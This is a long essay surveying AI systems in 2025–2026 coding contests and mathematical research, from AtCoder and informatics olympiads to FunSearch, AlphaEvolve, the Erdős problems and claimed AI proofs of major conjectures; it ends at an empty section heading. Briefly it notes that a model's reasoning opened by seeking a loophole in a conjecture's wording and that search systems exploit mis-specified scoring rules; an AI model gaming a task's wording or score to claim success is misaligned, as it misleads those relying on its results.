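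AtCoder is a Japanese contest site that brings a dozen of the world's best competitors to Tokyo each year. In its heuristic contests, competitors write programs to find the best solution they can to a problem with no single right answer, such as planning a route. In 2025 an OpenAI model led for most of the day before the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak (Psyho) overtook it. His score was about 9.5% higher, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025).

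Two months later, models entered the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where university teams of three share one computer. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems, which would have put it first. GPT-5 solved eleven, and an experimental model solved the last after nine submissions. An official ICPC judge marked the programs. An OpenAI researcher confirmed to Willison (2025) that the models could compile and test code but had no internet access. Writing for Google, Breuer (2025) reported in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems, including one that no university team solved.

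There is no 2026 ICPC result to compare with these. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave the dates of the 2026 finals as 15 to 20 November, but ICPC now lists them for 4 to 9 April 2027.

An AI agent won an AtCoder contest before the next Tokyo finals. Its developer, Sakana AI, reports that the agent beat 804 people in a four-hour heuristic contest, at a cost of about $1,300, with a method that did better than the one the organisers had in mind. The method is more interesting than the ranking because the organisers had not expected it, whereas a model that finds the intended solution to a new problem may have recognised a familiar type. The method could still be a new combination of known techniques.

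In July 2026 the AtCoder organisers chose a heuristic problem that they thought would suit people, but OpenAI's system won by a wide margin. Psyho guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

The algorithm final came next, and it is more directly relevant to the template explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that Psyho described AtCoder's problems in this division as very heavy on thinking and fairly easy to code. Such problems are close to the type that Zheng and colleagues had found models worst at. OpenAI's system solved all five problems, while no person solved the third or the fifth. The best human scored 4,300 points.

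Two hours into the contest, the model had failed several times on the fourth and fifth problems, and it needed about three hours for the fourth. In tests on earlier contests, it had usually solved every problem within an hour. It had no internet access, and an OpenAI researcher said it was comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small amount of extra software that let it use more computing power. OpenAI sponsored the event, but AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* had set out the points and penalties in its rules, and AtCoder's server judged the programs during the contest.

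### The informatics olympiad

NVIDIA researchers have published much more about how their model beat the best human at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, the programming counterpart of the mathematical olympiad. In 2024 an OpenAI system had narrowly missed a bronze medal there, and in 2025 another would have come sixth among 330 contestants. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers ran a version of their Nemotron model during the 2026 contest, before the problems became public.

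The model wrote up to 200 programs per problem, and the researchers' software submitted ten that differed from one another. The contest server returned a score for each part of the problem. The model used those scores and three of the earlier programs to write another 200, and this process repeated through the fourth round. In the fifth round, the model wrote 1,000 programs. The software ran them all on test inputs that the model had helped create, then submitted the best ten.

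This totals at most 1,800 programs per problem, compared with up to a million for AlphaCode, even though the olympiad's problems are much harder than most of those AlphaCode faced. The number of guesses did not have to grow enormously, as Davis had feared it would, because later models' guesses were far better.

The system scored 535.4 points out of 600. The human winner, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, as People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) confirms. The olympiad did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings, so NVIDIA is the only source for the claim that it followed the rules. Five later runs with a simpler version of the method averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so a typical run would have beaten Xu but the worst would have lost narrowly. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was also unequal in computing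 power, since no contestant has 760 specialised chips.

Their experiments also weaken the argument that a model trained by imitation can only copy. They trained a smaller Nemotron model to imitate another model's worked solutions to older contest problems, leaving the 2025 olympiad out of the training data. This training raised the model's average score on that olympiad, with one attempt, from 130 to 280. Reinforcement learning added only another 11 points.

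### Short, specified and judged

When AlphaCode appeared, a report on Slashdot cautioned that its skills did not necessarily match the work an ordinary programmer does. That is still a fair objection to contests, where the programs are short, the requirements are exact, and a server immediately checks whether each program works. In ordinary software development, customers are often unsure what they want, and a program can pass all its tests without doing what they need.

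On the 2025 informatics olympiad problems, NVIDIA's larger model averaged 304 points with one attempt, about 344 with ten chosen submissions per problem, and 502 after four more rounds of feedback. A large part of its final score therefore depended on the judging server's reports of which parts were right. On the 2025 ICPC problems, where the server reports only whether a program passes, the extra rounds raised the average number of problems solved from 9.0 to just 9.6. Ficek and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other kinds of programming.

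Heuristic contests address a small part of the objection, because nobody knows the best possible solution and contestants have to decide what to try next. But the task is still fully specified, and a computer calculates the score.

Despite these limitations, the claim that code models only copy has been refuted. A short problem with an automatic judge can still be new, and the winning programs could not have come from a stock of old answers. Evidence from ordinary software projects supports this. GitHub (2023) reported that fewer than 1% of Copilot's suggestions matched public code, and that matches almost never appeared when a programmer was working inside an existing application but were far more common in empty or nearly empty files. A large project gives the model a lot of specific code to fit in with, so the model is less likely to continue with a passage from somewhere else.

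Butterick's narrower worry still applies, because even rare copying can violate a licence. It also remains doubtful whether a model can build a large program from a vague request. The coding task in Marcus and Brundage's bet comes closer to testing this than any contest, because the person asking for the 10,000 lines of code is not an expert and cannot supply a precise specification.

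## New mathematical constructions and the Erdős problems

Unlike a contest problem, whose setter already knows a solution, a research problem has no known solution. One kind of research result, the construction, is an especially clear test of the remix view. A construction is a mathematical object, such as a set of points or a way of packing circles, whose existence proves or refutes a statement. If models can only return what is in their training data, they should never produce a construction that nobody had found before.

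Mathematical constructions are often extremely hard to find but easy to check, so nobody has to trust the model or its developer. Mathematicians also keep records of the best known constructions, so if the largest known set of some kind has 496 points and a model produces one with 512, the model cannot have copied it from the literature unless the record-keepers missed a paper.

### Cap sets

Those two numbers come from the cap set problem, which concerns points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of these points in which no three form a line, and the problem is to find the largest cap set for a given number of dimensions.

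In two dimensions, the nine points form a 3 × 3 grid. The four points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (2,2) would mean it was no longer a cap set, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) lie on a line. Some lines, such as (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0), wrap around the edge of the grid.

Five points are too many. Each row can contain at most two of them, so the rows contain two, two and one. Four lines pass through the point that is alone in its row, and together they cover the grid. One of these lines is the row itself, which contains none of the other four chosen points. Those four must therefore lie on the other three lines, so at least two of them share a line with the lone point, which puts three chosen points on one line.

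The card game Set is the four-dimensional version. Each card has four features with three possible values each, and players look for three cards that form a line. The largest collection without such a line has 20 cards.

Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points and far too many combinations to try. But a computer can easily check a proposed set of 512 points. The set has 130,816 pairs, and for each pair the computer looks up whether the one point that would complete a line is also in the set.

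### FunSearch

In December 2023 a team at Google DeepMind and several universities announced a set of that size. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a system that combines a language model with a verifier. The team wrote a fixed program that goes through all the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The model wrote only the rule that assigns the priorities.

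A simple rule would be to prefer points with no 2 in them. In two dimensions this gives the four-point set above, and in eight it gives 2⁸ = 256 points. FunSearch looks for better rules like this:

1. It starts with a trivial rule that gives every point the same priority.
2. It picks two of the better rules found so far and puts them in a prompt, the worse one first, followed by the heading of a third rule with nothing under it.
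3. The language model, a Google model for code called Codey, writes the third rule.
4. The verifier runs the fixed program with the new rule and counts the points in the resulting cap set. It discards rules that crash or take too long.
5. The new rule goes into the database with its score, and the process repeats about a million times.

The database consists of several separate populations of rules. Every four hours FunSearch deletes the worse half of the populations and restarts each deleted one from a good rule in a surviving population, so that the whole search does not get stuck on one mediocre idea. The model never changes, and its only information about earlier attempts is the two rules in its prompt.

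The earlier record of 496 came from an elaborate way of combining cap sets from lower dimensions. A simple way, pairing every point of the best six-dimensional set (112 points) with every point of the four-point set, gives 448. FunSearch reached 512 without any instructions on how to combine smaller sets. Only four of 140 runs did so, but one was enough to disprove the prediction that no system built on a language model could find a new mathematical object. That prediction had failed by the end of 2023, more than a year before LeCun denied that pure language models could invent anything new.

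FunSearch also made progress on the more important question of how fast cap sets grow. When the number of dimensions n is large, the largest cap set has roughly Cⁿ points, and mathematicians want to know C. The rule that avoids 2s shows that C is at least 2. FunSearch raised the best lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184 by finding an admissible set, which works as a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones.

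A person then looked at the winning rule and saw that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, a symmetry mathematicians had not known about. The researchers restricted FunSearch to sets with this symmetry, and the lower bound rose to 2.2202. That was the largest improvement in 20 years, although the best upper bound is still 2.756.

### The model's share of the credit

Ernest Davis, who had compared AlphaCode to well-trained monkeys, was also unimpressed by FunSearch. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024), he pointed out that the prompt doesn't state the problem to be solved. The model receives two priority rules and writes another in the same style, and the process repeats a million times. Davis argued that even a superhuman mathematician in Codey's place would have had no chance to use its abilities. In his view, the search found the cap set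 and the model only supplied variations. He gave 99.99% of the credit for the symmetry to Jordan Ellenberg, the mathematician on the team who spotted it.

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports an experiment that tests this objection by removing the language model. The researchers replaced the model, Codey, with a program that changed rules at random, for instance by swapping one arithmetic operation for another, and used each version to search for an admissible set with 3,003 members. Two of five runs with Codey found the full set after generating about two million programs, but no run with random changes came within 240 members of it, even after more than 50 million programs. The researchers had tuned the random changes by hand to make the known good rules reachable, and kept discovering operations they had left out.

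The method also failed when only the search was removed. When Codey wrote every program from the same starting prompt, with no earlier successes added, it never found the full set.

Davis pointed out how well the random version did without a neural network, but he also reported that the model was faster. In its best run, FunSearch started 1,161 members short of the target. It was 468 short after 840 calls to the model and 75 short after about 88,500. The random version needed more than a million attempts to get within 800.

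So the model did more than shuffle symbols. It had learned from human code what a sensible rule looks like, which made a hopeless search feasible. But this is knowledge of programming, not of cap sets, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues agree with Davis that the model probably uses little context about the problem. Like AlphaProof's silver medal, FunSearch's result is evidence about a model combined with a verifier, not about a language model alone, and it is poor evidence that the model understood any of the mathematics.

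### AlphaEvolve and its records

Part of Davis's objection doesn't apply to AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, because its users tell it what the problem is. They provide a description in ordinary language, a starting program and a verifier that scores results. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), language models then modify the better programs in a population and the verifier scores the new ones, much as in FunSearch.

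AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The method taught in schools needs 64 multiplications for two 4 × 4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 table of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Anyone can check the method by multiplying out the algebra.

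The count of 48 multiplications still stands, but its history is more complicated than DeepMind's announcement suggested. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) transformed AlphaEvolve's method into one that needs only fractions. They found this more useful version by studying the original's symmetries, and they mention in a footnote that someone had announced a similar result earlier. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (September 2026) reduces the number of additions and other simple operations to 204 but still uses 48 multiplications.

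Another of AlphaEvolve's records had been beaten by November 2025. AlphaEvolve had packed 26 circles of different sizes into a square with sides of length 1 so that their radii added up to 2.635, and an open-source system described in *GigaEvo* (2025) reached 2.636. AlphaEvolve's packing was still new when it was produced, but the narrow margin shows how small some of these improvements are. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that another open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, so the ability does not depend on one company's models.

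Such systems also fail often. The kissing number is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions, with coins instead of balls, it is six. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593, but in most dimensions these searches have only matched the known record.

These systems also need human guidance. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would guide it to valid solutions. If a scoring rule rewards the wrong thing, the system finds a clever solution to a different problem from the one intended. The people who wrote these rules therefore deserve part of the credit for the results, even though they did not know what the answers would be.

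### Open problems that were not open

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems, some with cash prizes. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. The list became a popular test for AI because the problems are short and precise and vary widely in difficulty.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that the model had found existing papers containing the solutions, and that "open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

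GPT-5's search was useful, since an old solution may be in an obscure journal and use different terminology. But it was retrieval, which is what models do according to the remix view. The episode also shows why a numerical record protects better against contamination than a problem's being listed as "open": specialists have compared their cap sets for decades, while nobody may have looked up a minor Erdős problem in years.

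Terence Tao helps keep a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. Like Mossel, he has warned that most failed attempts go unreported.

DeepMind researchers then ran a system called Aletheia on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) explains that Aletheia uses a Gemini model to write a solution in ordinary language, check it for mistakes, and revise it. This continues until the solution passes the check or the attempts run out. The model's checks can be wrong, so human experts also examined the results.

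Aletheia solved four open questions by itself, a success rate of about 0.6%. On their own scale, the researchers rated three of the solutions as having negligible novelty and one as having minor novelty. They describe most of the problems it solved as "quite elementary". They left out a fifth problem because it was nearly identical to a question in a 2012 exam used to select China's olympiad team.

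The rate is a poor guide to how Aletheia would do on a problem of ordinary difficulty, because the 700 include some that experts have failed to solve for decades. But it gives useful context for headlines in early 2026 about four solved Erdős problems, since the model had solved some neglected questions and failed on nearly all the others.

That changed within months. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Liam Price, an amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of Erdős problem 1196. People had worked on the problem for 60 years, starting from Erdős's own probabilistic approach. The model took a different route and proved the result in less than a page. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, called it a "Book Proof", after the book in which Erdős imagined God keeping the most elegant proof of every theorem.

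### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Erdős, a far more important result. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Erdős first asked in 1946.

Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs that are exactly 1 apart, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős noticed that a grid can give more pairs if the unit is a distance other than the spacing between neighboring points. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point in the middle of a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid so that this distance becomes 1 gives about 8n pairs.

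Algebra explains where the 16 come from. Treat each point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi. When a and b are whole numbers, these are called the Gaussian integers. Some ordinary primes split into two factors there:

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i)  and  13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)

Taking one factor from each gives different points at the same distance from zero:

(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i  and  (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

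Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of choices. But it also makes the distance longer, so the grid has to be larger, and most of the gain disappears. With the best choice of primes, Erdős got

n^(1 + c / log log n)

pairs for some constant c. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, or in symbols that the maximum is n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) stands for anything that shrinks to zero. The best upper bound anyone had proved, from 1984, was about n^(4/3).

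OpenAI's model proved that for some fixed δ greater than zero, there are arbitrarily large sets with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs. This disproves the conjecture, because the extra term in the exponent, δ, does not shrink as n grows.

The idea came from algebraic number theory, which studies number fields, systems that extend the ordinary fractions. A field's degree measures how much larger it is than the fractions. Erdős had in effect stayed in one field and used more and more primes, while the model kept a fixed set of primes and used larger and larger fields. In a suitable field of high degree, a single ordinary prime splits into many factors, and each pair of factors offers another choice. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) later gave a simplified proof in which all the choices come from the prime 101.

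Large fields usually introduce losses that would cancel the gain. The model avoided this by using a 1960s theorem by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich, which gives an infinite sequence of ever larger fields in which these losses stay limited. The proof takes a bounded region of a high-dimensional grid from each field and projects it onto the plane.

The calculation at the end is short. Write f for half the degree of the field. Suppose that the construction gives n points, with n at most Cᶠ, and that each has on average at least Bᶠ others at distance 1, where B and C don't depend on f and B is greater than 1. Counting each pair once, the number of pairs is at least

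½ × n × Bᶠ ≥ ½ × n^(1 + log B / log C)

and log B / log C stays the same however large the field becomes.

The simplified proof gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) soon improved this to 1.014. Even with that exponent, the extra factor n^0.014 reaches 2 only when n is about 3 × 10²¹, which is far too many points to draw.

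A computer can check a single cap set by going through its pairs, but this construction is an infinite family, so it needs a proof. Outside mathematicians checked it, and one of them, Daniel Litt, wrote that he did not need long to convince himself it was correct.

OpenAI says the model is general-purpose and was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor connected to software that searches through proof strategies. According to Alon and colleagues, it generated the mathematics in one go, and people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the presentation. The result is much stronger evidence than FunSearch against LeCun's claim about pure language models, because no verifier selected among a million attempts. A defender of that claim could still say that the model's long written reasoning is itself a kind of search. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance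 Problem* supports this to some extent, since it opens with a search for a loophole in the wording of the conjecture, but it is an edited summary and so provides limited evidence of what the model did.

### How original was the disproof?

Nine mathematicians wrote *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, and most of them added a personal comment. They agreed that the result was impressive. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it. The group disagreed, however, about how much originality the result had needed.

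Arul Shankar rated it highest. He thought it showed models "capable of having original ingenious ideas" and pointed out that most of the model's reasoning went into looking for a counterexample, although nearly all specialists believed the conjecture.

Bloom was surprised by the result, but less so when he learned that it was a counterexample, and less again when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own grid. He wrote that to find it, a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, think other number fields worth exploring, and know the right part of number theory. Each is unlikely, and the combination is very unlikely. The model met every condition, partly because it has such broad knowledge and can work without concern for wasted time. Bloom also noted that the disproof contains no new geometric tools, which a proof of the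 conjecture would probably have required.

Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof. He suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to find it. For the disproof, an expert might need only a few: look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, and try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010 breakthrough on a related problem would have needed many more hints because it brought in several surprising ideas.

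The last hint is worth more than it may seem. Will Sawin explained that the natural first step is to replace the Gaussian integers with some other fixed field, and that this gives exactly Erdős's bound again, whichever field one picks. Nothing in that calculation suggests that a sequence of larger fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample himself and had thought of increasing the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. He warned that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. His remark carries some weight because he is reporting his own failure. (In July he won a Fields Medal and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team.)

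Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the experts who wrote the commentary could have found the counterexample if someone had brought them together a month earlier to look for one. But nobody had a reason to. She added that the result doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof. The model's paper also did not cite closely related earlier work. When a person omits such references, colleagues assume that they did not know the work, but a model has in some sense read everything.

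Her complaint is the best argument for the remix view. The theorem about growing fields was decades old, other mathematicians had published stronger versions of it, and a key step resembles one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used for a different purpose. Every main ingredient was probably in the training data, but the disproof was not, because for 80 years nobody had known that the conjecture was false. If the disproof counts as recombination, then recombination can refute one of the best-known conjectures in geometry, and the recombination objection's premise that a recombination is never original work is false.

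Some critics now make the narrower claim that AI has not developed substantial new mathematical theory. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) argues that AI's mathematical results are either counterexamples or new uses of known techniques. It accepts that both take creativity but finds no case of AI developing a substantial new theory to solve a problem. François Charton, who works on AI for mathematics at Axiom Math, told Physics World in May that theory building was "completely out of reach right now".

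These claims are about the present limits of models, and the people who made them expect, or at least allow, that models will improve. Tsimerman doubts that the limits will last. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he recalled that people once said a model that could speak would never do mathematics, and later that a model that could do contest problems would never do research.

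## AI proofs of major open problems

Most famous open problems in mathematics ask whether a statement holds in infinitely many cases, so settling them takes a proof, not a record-breaking set of points. In February 2026 the best AI systems could prove some of the minor results that mathematicians had not yet published. By November one of them, working with a number theorist, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. These results count against the claim, put most plainly by LeCun, that language models cannot solve new problems, but some are stronger evidence than others because the amount of human help varied widely.

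*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) gives the optimists' claim as a template: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, manage some research-level tasks in some fields. A sceptic can dispute the extent of each "some", and a project called First Proof has measured several of them.

### Ten unpublished lemmas

On 5 February eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). According to the paper, they had already proved an answer to each in about five pages or less, but had never put the proofs online or presented them in a talk. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released the key about a week later. Models could search the internet freely, since no readable answers were supposed to be there.

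Most of the questions were lemmas, the small results that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger theorem. One concerns networks of points joined by edges. If each point u has a number xᵤ, the network's total is the sum of (xᵤ − xᵥ)² over all edges, where u and v are the edge's endpoints. A set of points is "ε-light" if, for every choice of numbers, the edges inside the set contribute at most a fraction ε of the total. The question is whether some constant c > 0 guarantees every network of N points an ε-light set with at least cεN points. If 100 points are all joined to one another and ε is 0.1, the light sets are those with at most ten points, but the question is hard to settle for all networks.

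According to Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the test's rules barred people from giving the models mathematical help, but the organisers did not enforce them. OpenAI's models received "expert feedback" from mathematicians, while Google's team said nobody had intervened in the work of Aletheia, the system it had tried on the Erdős problems.

The best public models proved two of the ten problems. Neither success is strong evidence of originality, because a nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed, and the tenth was about how to apply a standard method, named in the problem, efficiently. The companies did better. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that, after experts checked the proofs, OpenAI had solved five and Aletheia six, with some disagreement about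 one of the six. Together, AI systems at least partly solved about eight. They also produced what Litt called "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

As the answers came out, Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Howlett that the few correct solutions he had seen had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics", whereas he and his colleagues were trying to build the mathematics of the 21st. His remark was about how original the methods were, not whether the models had solved anything, since an old-fashioned proof of a new lemma is still a new proof.

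The organisers ran the next two rounds themselves, which removed the doubt about human help.

| Round | Longest human proof | Who ran the systems | Solved by at least one system | Best single system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 5 pages | Anyone | About 8 of 10, some partially | Aletheia, 6 |
| June 2026 | 8 pages | First Proof | 7 of 10 | ProofCouncil, 7 |
| October 2026 | 12 pages | First Proof | 10 of 10 | ProofCouncil, 9 |

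ProofCouncil is an academic team's harness, software that calls a model many times and has it check its work. In the June round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave each system 24 hours to work without interacting with anyone. Thirty experts then refereed the solutions, which were labelled with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. One system solved a problem about random differential equations with a correct proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. No system made real progress on a problem in metric geometry.

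In October the organisers also tested GPT-6 Astra without a harness. First Proof (2026) reports that it solved seven of the ten problems for $36, with no human input. By then critics could no longer attribute such results to hidden help from mathematicians or to a literature search. Results on Olympiad problems had already refuted the claim that language models cannot solve new problems set by someone else, and these results refute it for research questions too.

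### From lemmas to famous conjectures

Eight days before First Proof published that result, OpenAI released hundreds of papers at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems in the release, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI gave its model. (Williams counts 706 results.) OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems attempted. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the complaint that AI is good mainly at finding counterexamples no longer fits. Checking was uneven. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI withdrew three and repaired 14 within days. It published its prompts for only ten, so outsiders cannot tell how much guidance the model had on the rest.

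The biggest results of the autumn also differ in how much people contributed and how anyone checked them.

| Date | Result | System | People's part | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI | Disputed | A written proof and a Lean proof that do not match |
| 26 October | Local smoothing conjecture | OpenAI | No human author named | Lean |
| 26 October | Quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions | OpenAI | No human author named; builds on earlier human work | Computer check and five outside experts |
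| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Claude (Anthropic) | Months of guidance from Alpöge | Lean, with several independent checkers |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic, then OpenAI | AI wrote both proofs | Lean |
| 23 November | Linear-time spanning trees | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Three authors verified and simplified | The three authors |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water flows:

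∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. The open problem was whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or can "blow up" after a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, describe the argument over credit that followed OpenAI's announcement. They quote the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem: "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment."

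Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, the mathematician at Anthropic, had just released related work showing that several fluid equations, including the version with no viscosity, can blow up under a smooth outside force. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, credits the plan to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Their approach repeatedly adds small, fine ripples to an existing flow, so that the slower motion amplifies each new set at the right moment. They had made this work only with rougher forces. Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that the arguments extending it to smooth forces had "significant AI input".

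In November Alpöge and Buckmaster followed this with a Navier–Stokes proof that needs no outside force, which Williams calls stronger than OpenAI's. It takes one of the expected paths, according to Tao (2026) in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A computer builds a flow that nearly repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution exists nearby. In both cases AI helped finish a plan people had already made, so the results are new but are weak evidence that AI can think of new methods.

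The local smoothing conjecture, posed in 1991, proposes a limit on how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) announced that its models had found a proof on 18 October and formalized it in Lean the next day. The result settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

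The Yang–Mills proof shows that a theory of the particles carrying the strong nuclear force makes mathematical sense. This is half of another Millennium problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

VP ≠ VNP is about the difficulty of arithmetic. For a table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, both have n! terms (over three million when n is 10), but a well-known method computes the determinant in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with n. The new proofs show that no such method exists for the permanent using only additions and multiplications. Aaronson discussed them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), alongside an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree, which connects a whole network using the set of links with the lowest total weight. The algorithm takes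 time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. Its three human authors wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". This statement matters more for the remix view than the algorithm's practical value, because authors seldom have a reason to understate their own contribution.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which connects the whole numbers with the primes:

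ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … = ∏ 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ)

The product runs over all primes p. The formula works only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other points have real part ½.

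Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains what this means for primes. Suppose each whole number x had an independent chance of 1/ln x of being prime. The hypothesis implies that the true count of primes stays about as close to the expected one as it would if chance really were at work:

|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C √x ln x

Here π(x) is the number of primes up to x, Li(x) is the expected number and C is a constant. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the expected number is about 78,627. The difference of roughly 130 is small compared with √1,000,000 = 1,000.

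Earlier in the autumn, an OpenAI paper had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which states that the real parts of these zeros lie between ⅛ and ⅞. Aaronson thought this already had most of the consequences for number theory. The paper lists no human author, and a spokesperson told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that it was the work of everyone at OpenAI.

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note that began by saying he believed he had discovered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) points out that people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year and nearly all are wrong, but that this one came from a serious number theorist and consisted of computer code.

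Nobody outside Anthropic can say exactly who contributed what. Alpöge wrote that he had brought the work to the right setting and that Claude then "flew, and danced, and sparkled" near the end. Quanta Magazine judged that the result, unlike other recent ones, seemed to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) called Alpöge perhaps the most adept of anyone at getting new theorems out of AI, but could not say how much of this was skill and how much was access to better models and more computing power. The Clay Institute has the same difficulty. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, reports that its president said the institute had drawn up the prize rules "in a pre-AI era" and had not decided whether to pay.

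The Riemann proof is therefore weak evidence against the claim that a model cannot do such work alone. First Proof's lemmas are much less important but are better evidence on that point. The Riemann proof does refute the idea that models can help only with minor or neglected problems.

### What 17 million lines of Lean establish

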